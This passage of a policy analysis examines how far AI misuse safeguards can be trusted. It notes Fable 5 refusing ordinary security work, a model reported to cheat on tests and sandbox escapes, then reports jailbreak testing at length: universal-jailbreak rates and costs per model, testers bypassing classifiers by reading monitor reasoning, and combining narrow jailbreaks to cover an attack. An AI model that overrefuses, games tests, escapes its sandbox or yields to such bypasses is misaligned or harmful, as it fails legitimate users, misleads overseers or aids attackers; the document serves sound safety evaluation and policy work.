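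The estimate of ten groups is the least well-supported number in this example. The safeguards could let through one group in ten if the true figure is one, but only one in a thousand if it is a hundred. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the right figure. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can often use historical rates of component failure, while estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative or rest on expert opinion. Attackers, unlike faulty components, also change their behaviour when safeguards change.

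Even nuclear estimates can be too optimistic. By the end of 2011, at least five commercial reactors had suffered severe core damage in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is roughly one case per 3,000 reactor-years, while the US goal is one per 10,000. This record is a reason for caution about much smaller probabilities, though it doesn't show that US reactors miss the goal, because only one of the five was American.

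The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, raised a practical version of this objection to one plan for federal AI rules. The plan relied on evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to build. A government that set a numerical limit before anyone could test a model against it might end up approving whatever developers submitted.

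Developers could also manipulate the numbers. If a company supplies the estimate, it can assume fewer attackers or less help from the model until the total falls below the limit. It can pass a test like xAI's by choosing questions that its model reliably refuses. An authority can make this harder by keeping the test questions secret, using its own estimates of the number of attackers and publishing its assumptions. However, its officials could also manipulate the estimates to approve a company they favoured or block one they disliked.

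Capability thresholds are easier to test, but the risk at a given capability level can change. It rises when a jailbreak spreads or a developer opens a restricted model to the public, even if the model is no more capable than before. An authority would therefore have to recalculate the thresholds when safeguards or access changed, as well as when someone released a stronger model.

Limiting the risk from each model doesn't necessarily limit the total risk to the public. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a fixed historical standard from one that counts only the risk a new model adds, and warns that the second can lead to "risk creep". If ten models each added 1 in 1,000 to the annual probability of a catastrophe, together they would add about 1 in 100, even if every developer met its own limit. No developer can set a limit for the whole market, which is one of the better reasons for a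 public authority to do it. The authority would then have to decide how to divide the permitted risk between companies, and it couldn't control models from abroad that anyone can download.

### The limits that nobody states

Supporters of public limits reply that decision-makers have a risk threshold even if they refuse to state it. A company that won't spend $10 million to cut the annual probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 is acting as if preventing that catastrophe were worth less than $10 billion. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he accepted some level of risk on the public's behalf without saying what it was.

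People already make decisions about how many deaths are acceptable, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks it wrong in principle to set a number. It is a weaker answer to doubts about whether the risk can be measured. A person who decides in a hurry may have no consistent threshold in mind, and a published number that nobody can check could make the public too confident. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* doubts that anyone can truly certify a model as safe, and compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress.

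An authority could still publish a rough risk limit now without requiring anyone to certify that a model is safe. It could ask developers to estimate a model's risk as a range instead of a single figure. If the whole range fell below the limit, the model could go on sale. If only part of it did, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards, restrict who could use the model or find better evidence. In biology, where the ranges are likely to be very wide, this could keep some useful functions off the market for years.

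## The case for relying less on safeguards

A developer that has to meet a risk limit can strengthen its safeguards or arrange its releases so that less depends on them. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks calls safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the capability is still in the model and well-resourced attackers will keep looking for ways to reach it.

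People who agree with Maor draw different conclusions. Some would keep the most dangerous capabilities out of general release and offer them only to vetted users. Others expect attackers to get these capabilities whatever one developer does. They see safeguards as a way to delay attackers while society strengthens its defences.

### Tiered access in 2026

Under tiered access, a developer sells a restricted model to the public and gives vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. Knowing who the user is helps the developer tell a paid security test from an attack, which a classifier often can't do from the text alone.

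Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The News International's *Claude Mythos* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation among the partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, along with a share of $100 million in free credits, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*. By June the programme included about 200 organisations, which could then use Mythos 5. Anthropic also planned a version of Fable 5 for selected biologists that would drop the biology safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so that users got only the capability their work required.

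OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Mythos Preview, also only in part, according to Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). With GPT-5.6, it reserved the strongest defensive functions for members of its Daybreak Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. OpenAI later restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra too.

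*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploits. The developer learns from registration which organisation holds an account, but not what each employee does with it. Tiered access therefore still depends on account controls and monitoring, which are safeguards too.

### Who is left out, who chooses and who gets in

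Defenders outside these programmes have to use the public model. When Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

The organisations most at risk may also be the least likely to get access. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that AI is likely to hit small, poorly funded operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government especially hard. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because attacking them wasn't worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort. These operators benefit when Glasswing partners repair widely used software. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to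 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic. But a small waterworks with outdated systems may be slow to install the repairs.

Whoever chooses the partners also gives them a commercial advantage. Mowshowitz calls Glasswing's launch partners "the heaviest of corporate hitters", while a smaller rival that is left out has to secure its products with weaker tools. Officials could also play favourites if they chose the partners, but published admission criteria would make favouritism easier to spot.

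Adding partners leaves fewer organizations excluded but makes leaks more likely. If each partner has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an intruder use its account, the chance that at least one does so is about 22% with 50 partners and about 63% with 200. The dispute over a South Korean telecommunications firm's access to Mythos showed that officials already worried about such leaks. However, a developer can cancel a stolen account as soon as it notices the theft.

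### Toner's adaptation buffer

Restricting access to a capability works only while attackers can't get it elsewhere. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that this period never lasts long. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, securing models against theft and building safeguards.

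She points out that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip in a couple of years. Governments can track the few developers at the frontier. But they would have to watch more and more people to stop anyone from getting a given capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid.

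Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, and that even those controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits also block beneficial uses.

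Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help infrastructure operators rework their security, build the best models into defensive software and plan how to recover from a major attack.

The buffer begins when someone can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasting lengthens it, as does anything that delays wide access. Toner supports modest delays, such as keeping frontier models private for some months, but objects to trying to stop the capability from spreading permanently. She accepts that adaptation may fail, because AI may advance too fast or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

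### How far behind open-weight models are

When the buffer ends depends largely on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag between open and closed models. It gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. For each open model, it then looked for the earlier closed model that performed about as well. CAISI (2026) made a similar comparison.

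| Who compared | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber capability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

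AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capability for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer figures may still slightly overstate the gap, because AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance.

The lag can also shrink suddenly. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. In mid-August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September, Anthropic was describing GLM-5.3 as comparable to its own Mythos Preview, announced about five months earlier. In June, Anthropic had expected rivals to take another six to twelve months to release comparable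 models with fewer protections.

Defenders can regain a lead when a better closed model comes out. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and says it is better at finding vulnerabilities. But attackers keep whatever they have already gained from GLM-5.3.

### What four to seven months can buy

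Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking capability at the start of January, and an open-weight model matches it four to seven months later. Suppose also that once people can use the capability freely, they carry out a total of 100 serious attacks a month. The table shows the number of attacks in the first year.

| Response | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,200 | 1,200 |
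| Safeguard that stops 90% of attacks | 840 | 570 |
| Safeguard that stops 99% of attacks | 804 | 507 |
| Safeguard that stops 90%, and defences that halve attacks after the lag | 440 | 320 |

Improving the safeguard from 90% to 99% would prevent only 36 to 63 more attacks, because the safeguard does nothing once attackers have the open model. Delaying the open model by another month would prevent 90. Better defences would prevent 250 to 400 and would keep working in later years.

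The value of a suspension depends on its timing in the same way. If a universal jailbreak completely defeated the safeguard in March, taking the model offline for two weeks would prevent about 50 attacks, but in December it would prevent almost none.

Four months is little time to halve the number of attacks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median gap of 19 days between a security fix for the Firefox browser and the release that included it. That would allow about six rounds of fixes in four months. Vulnerabilities in business software typically take many weeks or months to fix, so a hospital might manage one or two rounds in that time.

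Events since the release of GLM-5.3 give mixed evidence on whether defenders had enough time. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, called "Black October", then strained security teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous. Disclosures alone don't show that attackers are winning, because defenders also disclose flaws to get them fixed. Lambert adds that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. He thinks open models help defenders too. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

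### The weakest-model argument

Attackers can also switch to a poorly guarded closed model. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that attackers refused by one model will probably try several others. The security of the whole system therefore depends heavily on the weakest capable models they can reach.

Suppose two models can write the exploit an attacker wants, but bypassing the safeguards costs $20,000 on one and $100 on the other. The attacker will pay $100, even if the first developer improves its safeguards until a bypass costs $1 million. Suspending the better-guarded model wouldn't change the attacker's cost either, but it would take the model away from its legitimate users. In FAR.AI's tests, the cost of a bypass also differed more than a hundredfold between leading models.

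The argument fails if only one model has the capability an attacker needs, because the attacker then can't switch to another. That situation may not last long. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attacks, and within weeks GPT-5.5 became the second to complete one of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But a second model makes little difference to an attacker if its safeguards are just as strong, so the argument depends on whether any poorly guarded model has the capability.

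In July, no leading open-weight model could produce the hardest exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models managed to run their own code in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3, a new Chinese model that beat GLM-5.2 on the same tests, did so in none. It also completed a simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. An attacker who expects to be caught after one failure would therefore be much less likely to succeed after switching to Kimi K3.

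So the weakest-model argument applied to only some uses of Fable 5 in June. It applied to the results in the Amazon report if weaker models could reproduce them, as Anthropic claimed. But if the bypass had unlocked the hardest exploits, attackers couldn't have switched to an open model, and the suspension could have prevented harm. Attackers gained that option when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular also saw the model succeed at multistage attacks.

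### What imperfect safeguards still do

Supporters of safeguards reply that a safeguard can reduce harm even if someone eventually gets past it. Before Fable 5's release, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried an earlier version of the model's safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8. The company needed five days and custom software to exploit one Firefox vulnerability, according to SC Media. A criminal who took that long would give the developer five days to notice and close the account. FAR.AI also describes how attackers may give up, or act suspiciously enough for security staff to catch them, before they find a weak model.

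These benefits mostly disappear when an equally capable open model is available. Nobody monitors an attacker who runs a model on private computers, and the attack may cost less. In AISI's tests, one long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Safeguards might also lengthen the lag. Some developers train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Meserole says this can copy the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards. Classifiers that block answers about exploits keep those answers out of the training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. That explanation is a conjecture, and GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap a month later, so any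 delay was short for at least one rival.

The balance may be different in biology. AISI warns that its estimates of the lag apply only to cyber capability, and a society can't update people's immune systems the way it updates a browser. Toner's suggested defences include universal flu vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, all of which could take years. She thought the buffer had already begun, because models were close enough to helping novices make known pathogens. If the defences take longer to build than rivals need to catch up, the case for keeping the capability out of general release is stronger, because each month of delay is worth more. But one developer's restraint would protect people only until someone published the weights of an equally capable model.

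## Whether residual risk can be measured

A government can't set a risk limit or decide that a model is safe enough to stay online without some idea of how much risk the model's safeguards leave. Developers and outside testers publish many figures, but these count things like hours of testing or blocked requests, not harm. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

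### Hours of testing and requests blocked

Developers often report how long testers spent looking for a jailbreak, as Anthropic does for its classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single AI chip. With the safeguards on, the best attack from that search let the model solve 10% of the tasks on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none with the same attack.

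The UK's AISI also tested GPT-5.6 before its launch and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as developing exploits, seemingly without reducing the model's abilities. Unlike real attackers, however, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

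The total number of hours spent testing is hard to interpret unless the developer also explains how skilled the testers were, what they could see and what counted as success.

Another common measure is the share of dangerous requests that a safeguard blocks. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The system missed nearly one in five cybersecurity cases, although the model itself might still have refused some of them.

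The protection may be better than that figure suggests, because a serious attack takes many steps. If an attacker needs five dangerous answers and the monitor has a 19.4% chance of missing each one, all five get through only about once in 3,600 tries. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on one task for this reason, since real help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak can use the same disguise at every step, so if it works once, it will probably work all five times.

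The share blocked also depends heavily on who asks and how. The biosecurity group SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that, among 52 models, the least cautious refused under 10% of dangerous biology questions and the most cautious refused almost all. This test is a good way to find models with hardly any safeguards, but a model that refuses a plain question may still answer a disguised one.

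### The price of a universal jailbreak

In its July 2026 tests, FAR.AI tried to measure how hard it is to find a disguise that works. It combined 67 techniques into 1,500 attacks and used the same set on all four models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A computer assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

FAR.AI tested the attacks using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. The remaining attacks then had to succeed on at least half of another 24. FAR.AI ran those that passed on all 72 requests and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%).

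| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI therefore spent a total of only about $3,700 on these attacks against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

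Counting refusals can miss large differences in how well models resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI also gave each model the 360 requests without a jailbreak, ten times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a harmful answer to only one of the requests, yet 46% of the expert's attacks were universal against Gemini and none were against Sol.

The cost estimates are less reliable than the ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity at $24, which is again total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical paper also estimates that finding one jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably would cost an attacker $206 if they drop unpromising attacks early, and $954 if they test every attack in full. Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their cost model and found that the ranking of the AI models never changed. A regulator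 could use the study to decide which model needs attention first, but not to work out what a criminal would pay, because an attacker without FAR.AI's tools would have to build some, and one who finds a working jailbreak on a forum pays nothing for the search.

FAR.AI used another AI model to grade the answers, then had people check 600 of them. The automated grader wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless responses as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology it missed a third. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, which is below the 75% bar. This may partly explain why the study's cost estimates record no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but it can't be the whole reason, because the same method found ten in the older Grok 4.3.

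Grader error is a less likely explanation for the clean results of Fable 5 and Sol. When people checked 200 answers from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no jailbreaks that the grader had missed. However, all 360 requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place. FAR.AI also checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or gave an attacker more than other tools would. The price is therefore the cost of getting convincing answers, which may be more or less useful than they look.

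### What a clean record can prove

When testers find no successful attacks, they can still estimate an upper limit on how often attacks would succeed. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is larger than about 3/n, that chance is below 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n attempts with no successes, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is at most 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

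A tester who fails 300 times can rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million failures. If the tester succeeds once in n attempts, the upper limit on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer classifiers. If those attempts had been independent, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 42,000.

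FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 and on Sol produced no universal jailbreak, so at most about 0.3% of such attacks should work. But FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so this result can't rule out 300,000 universal jailbreaks (0.3% of 100 million).

Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to calculate a minimum cost for an attack. If at most 3 in 1,000 attacks work, an attacker needs at least 333 tries on average to find one that does, and each try costs money. They calculate with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or Sol by this method would cost at least $14,200. This is a statistical lower bound, not the amount FAR.AI spent. A lucky attacker could pay much less than the average. If the rate were exactly 3 in 1,000, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 tries.

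All these limits assume that the next attempt will be like the previous ones. But attackers adapt, so a thousand failures with fixed attacks are weak evidence about an attacker who learns from every refusal. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of those the expert designed. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, expertise raised the share from 1.8% to 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, and FAR.AI deliberately left out methods that revise an attack after each response, which are often more powerful.

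Attackers also share what they find. Suppose a safeguard stops all but one attempt in a million, and the one that succeeds is a universal jailbreak. If the attacker posts it online, others who use it will very likely succeed until the developer fixes the flaw, so the failure rate measured in testing no longer describes the risk.

Two sound tests of the same model can produce very different results, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it in mid-July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found them in every round of its testing. In early August, an AI Frontiers article co-written by Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reported a universal jailbreak that had gotten Sol to help with cyberattacks. The article doesn't specify who found the jailbreak or when, so it may be one of those AISI found.

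The results are compatible because the tests represented different kinds of attacker. FAR.AI's random search resembles what someone would do by blindly combining published tricks, while AISI's testers were experts who could see inside the defences. Most serious attackers probably fall somewhere between them. The same caution applies to Fable 5, for which AISI had needed only hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges.

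### From one attempt to a whole campaign

Testers can also measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives this rate for 54 models, using attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. In early December 2026, the company put the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological requests. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

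The company also runs public contests to break anonymous models. In November, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8% per message. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest.

On average, each participant sent about 1,260 messages. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent that many would almost certainly succeed at least once. Yet about three-quarters of the participants never broke any model. Many of them may have sent far fewer messages, since someone who sent only ten would have about a 75% chance of never succeeding, or they may have been less skilled. Either way, the average rate is a poor guide to what a particular attacker will achieve, which depends on their skill and how long they keep trying.

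Developers can cut an attacker's efforts short by banning the account. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a ban. The chance that an attempt fails and leads to a ban is then 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.0495. If the attacker keeps trying until they succeed or are banned, their probability of success is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%.

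An attacker with ten accounts fails only if all ten fail. If the accounts are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The table shows what happens if the developer makes successes ten times rarer, bans accounts four times as readily, or does both.

| Success per attempt | Ban after a failure | One account | Ten accounts | A hundred accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
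| 1% | 5% | 17% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

If a developer makes both improvements, the risk from an attacker with ten accounts falls from 84% to 5%, but the risk from one who can open a hundred accounts is still 39%. Identity checks that make new accounts hard to get may therefore matter as much as a better classifier. The real probabilities could be lower than those in the table if the developer links the accounts and bans them together, or higher because the attacker learns from each ban. Banning accounts more readily would also hit more innocent users, especially security workers whose requests look like attacks.

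### Turning test results into expected harm

The UK's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for deciding whether safeguards are good enough:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. "Users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks" is a rule for users. The matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
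2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and others keep the defences effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, in which hired testers play the attacker. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or review it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because people will invent new jailbreaks after the release.
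5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements, and ideally shares its reasoning with outsiders.

These steps would have clarified the June dispute, because Anthropic and the government never agreed on what Fable 5's safeguards had to achieve. But the principles don't define how well safeguards must perform to pass. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identifies the need to decide which measurements to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk.

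In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, develop one possible answer. They imagine a developer whose model could help a novice with a budget under $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguarded model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

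Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need answered. Testers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how long they take and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The testers keep their accounts so that bans don't interrupt their work. Whenever the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time needed to open a new account, as measured by a separate team. The result is an estimate of how much extra time an attacker would need because of the safeguards.

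The developer then estimates how that delay affects the risk. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Added harm per year = a × D × (P₁ − P₀)

Here a is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. P₁ is the average chance of success when the safeguarded model is available, and P₀ is the chance without it. To find P₁, the developer estimates an attacker's chance of success after a given time with an unprotected model. If the safeguards add 20 weeks, attackers reach the same chance 20 weeks later, and some will give up first.

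Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage, and each has a 1% chance of success without the model. The model's help raises that chance to 5% for anyone who persists long enough, while those who give up earlier stay at 1%. These numbers are invented.

| | Unprotected model | Safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for a 5% chance | 10 weeks | 30 weeks |
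| Attackers who persist that long | 60% | 10% |
| Average chance of success | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Added harm per year | $480 million | $80 million |

In the example, the safeguards prevent $400 million of expected harm a year because most attackers give up, even though a jailbreak is still possible. An authority that had set its limit on the remaining expected harm at $100 million would allow the model, while one that had set it at $50 million would not.

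Clymer and colleagues would have testers keep looking for jailbreaks after the release, since finding a better one shortens the delay. If the estimate approaches the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed a long time to carry out their plans. A month's response time would be short enough in that case, but far too long if an attacker could cause the same harm in a few days.

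### The weakest inputs

Red-teaming supplies only one number in the example above, the extra 20 weeks. The developer also tests what the unprotected model can do, but has to rely mostly on expert judgement for the number of attackers, their persistence and the harm from each success.

Attackers are hard to count because those planning something serious try to hide it, and very few people have ever attempted a mass-casualty attack. The safety case also assumes that the number of attackers stays fixed, but a jailbreak that makes an attack easier, or news of a successful attack, could attract people who would otherwise never have tried.

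How much harm a delay prevents depends on how long attackers persist. If every attacker in the example were willing to work for 30 weeks, the safeguards would prevent none of the harm from them, however accurately the testers had measured the delay. Paid testers can't show when a real attacker would give up, because their reasons to continue are different from an attacker's. The harm from each successful attack also varies enormously. An intrusion might delay one company's work by a week or shut down a hospital, and a few extreme cases could account for most of the average harm.

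These errors multiply, so if the number of attackers, the share who persist and the damage per success are each three times what the developer assumed, the added harm is 27 times as large, or about $2.2 billion instead of $80 million. If each is a third of what the developer assumed, the added harm is about $3 million, and honest experts could easily disagree by that much.

A regulator can be more confident about which of two sets of safeguards is better than about how much harm remains. In the example, the safeguards remove five-sixths of the added harm whatever the number of attackers or the damage per success, provided the safeguards don't change either of them. But the regulator still needs an estimate of the remaining harm to apply a fixed risk limit.

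Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is usually more useful than no model. A model does make disagreements easier to locate, because two experts whose calculations give $3 million and $2.2 billion can see which assumption they disagree on. They couldn't see this if they had only called the risk "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

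The method covers novices who need many answers over at least two weeks, such as someone trying to make a biological weapon. The researchers say this kind of safety case is difficult to make where a few requests are enough to do significant harm. A skilled intruder may need only one working exploit, so this safety case would not have settled whether Fable 5 should stay online in June.

### Data that would narrow the dispute

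Developers could replace some of these guesses with records they already hold. They know how many accounts they ban for serious misuse, how many attempts come before a ban and, in some cases, whether the same person returns. If most people stop after a few refusals, even an imperfect safeguard prevents a lot of harm, which supports tolerating minor failures. If banned users routinely return with new accounts, they may eventually succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work, so developers have more reason to halt access when a serious bypass appears.

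These records leave out attackers nobody notices. A developer could estimate how many it misses by hiring testers to run realistic attacks among its ordinary traffic. If the monitors caught 80 of 100 such attacks and also found 40 real ones, the developer would estimate that there were about 50 real attacks in total. That estimate would be too low if real attackers hid better than the testers.

Outside testers could repeat AISI's work on Sol with two equally skilled groups, one that sees the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels and one that has only an ordinary customer's access. If the second group needed months to find what the first found in hours, AISI's results would be less alarming. If it needed only days, a clean result like FAR.AI's would offer little reassurance about skilled attackers.

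Governments would also need the same figures for every model. AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearing house that would receive reports of jailbreaks and publish how often people find them in each model, how serious they are and how long developers take to fix them. Testers could also report how much of its ability the model keeps under each jailbreak. OpenAI has published this for the best attack from its automated search. When the safeguards were not blocking anything, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak itself barely reduced the model's performance.

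Better records would help most with frequent crimes such as fraud and ordinary hacking, where investigators could note whether an AI model had made a difference. They would help much less with rare catastrophes. Even if five years passed without anyone using an AI model in a mass-casualty attack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year by the rule of three, or one attack every 20 months.

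## Whether narrow failures stay narrow and are fixed in time

People who would keep a model online after a narrow jailbreak rely on two factual claims: that the jailbreak gives an attacker little help, and that the developer fixes it before anyone uses it to do harm. Both are plausible, but developers have published few of the records needed to check them.

### How narrow failures combine

In a serious cyberattack, an intruder has to study the target, find a way in, obtain passwords, reach more valuable systems and steal data without raising an alarm. A narrow jailbreak may help with one of these stages and leave the rest blocked. The remaining blocks protect well against novices, who need help with every stage, but less well against experts, because an expert who is stuck on one stage needs only a jailbreak that covers it.

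An attacker can also combine narrow jailbreaks. Suppose an attack has six stages and each jailbreak gets the AI to help with one of them at random. The table shows the chance that the attacker's jailbreaks cover every stage they can't manage alone.

| Jailbreaks collected | Needs help with one stage | Needs help with two | Needs help with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| 10 | 84% | 69% | 27% |
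| 20 | 97% | 95% | 85% |

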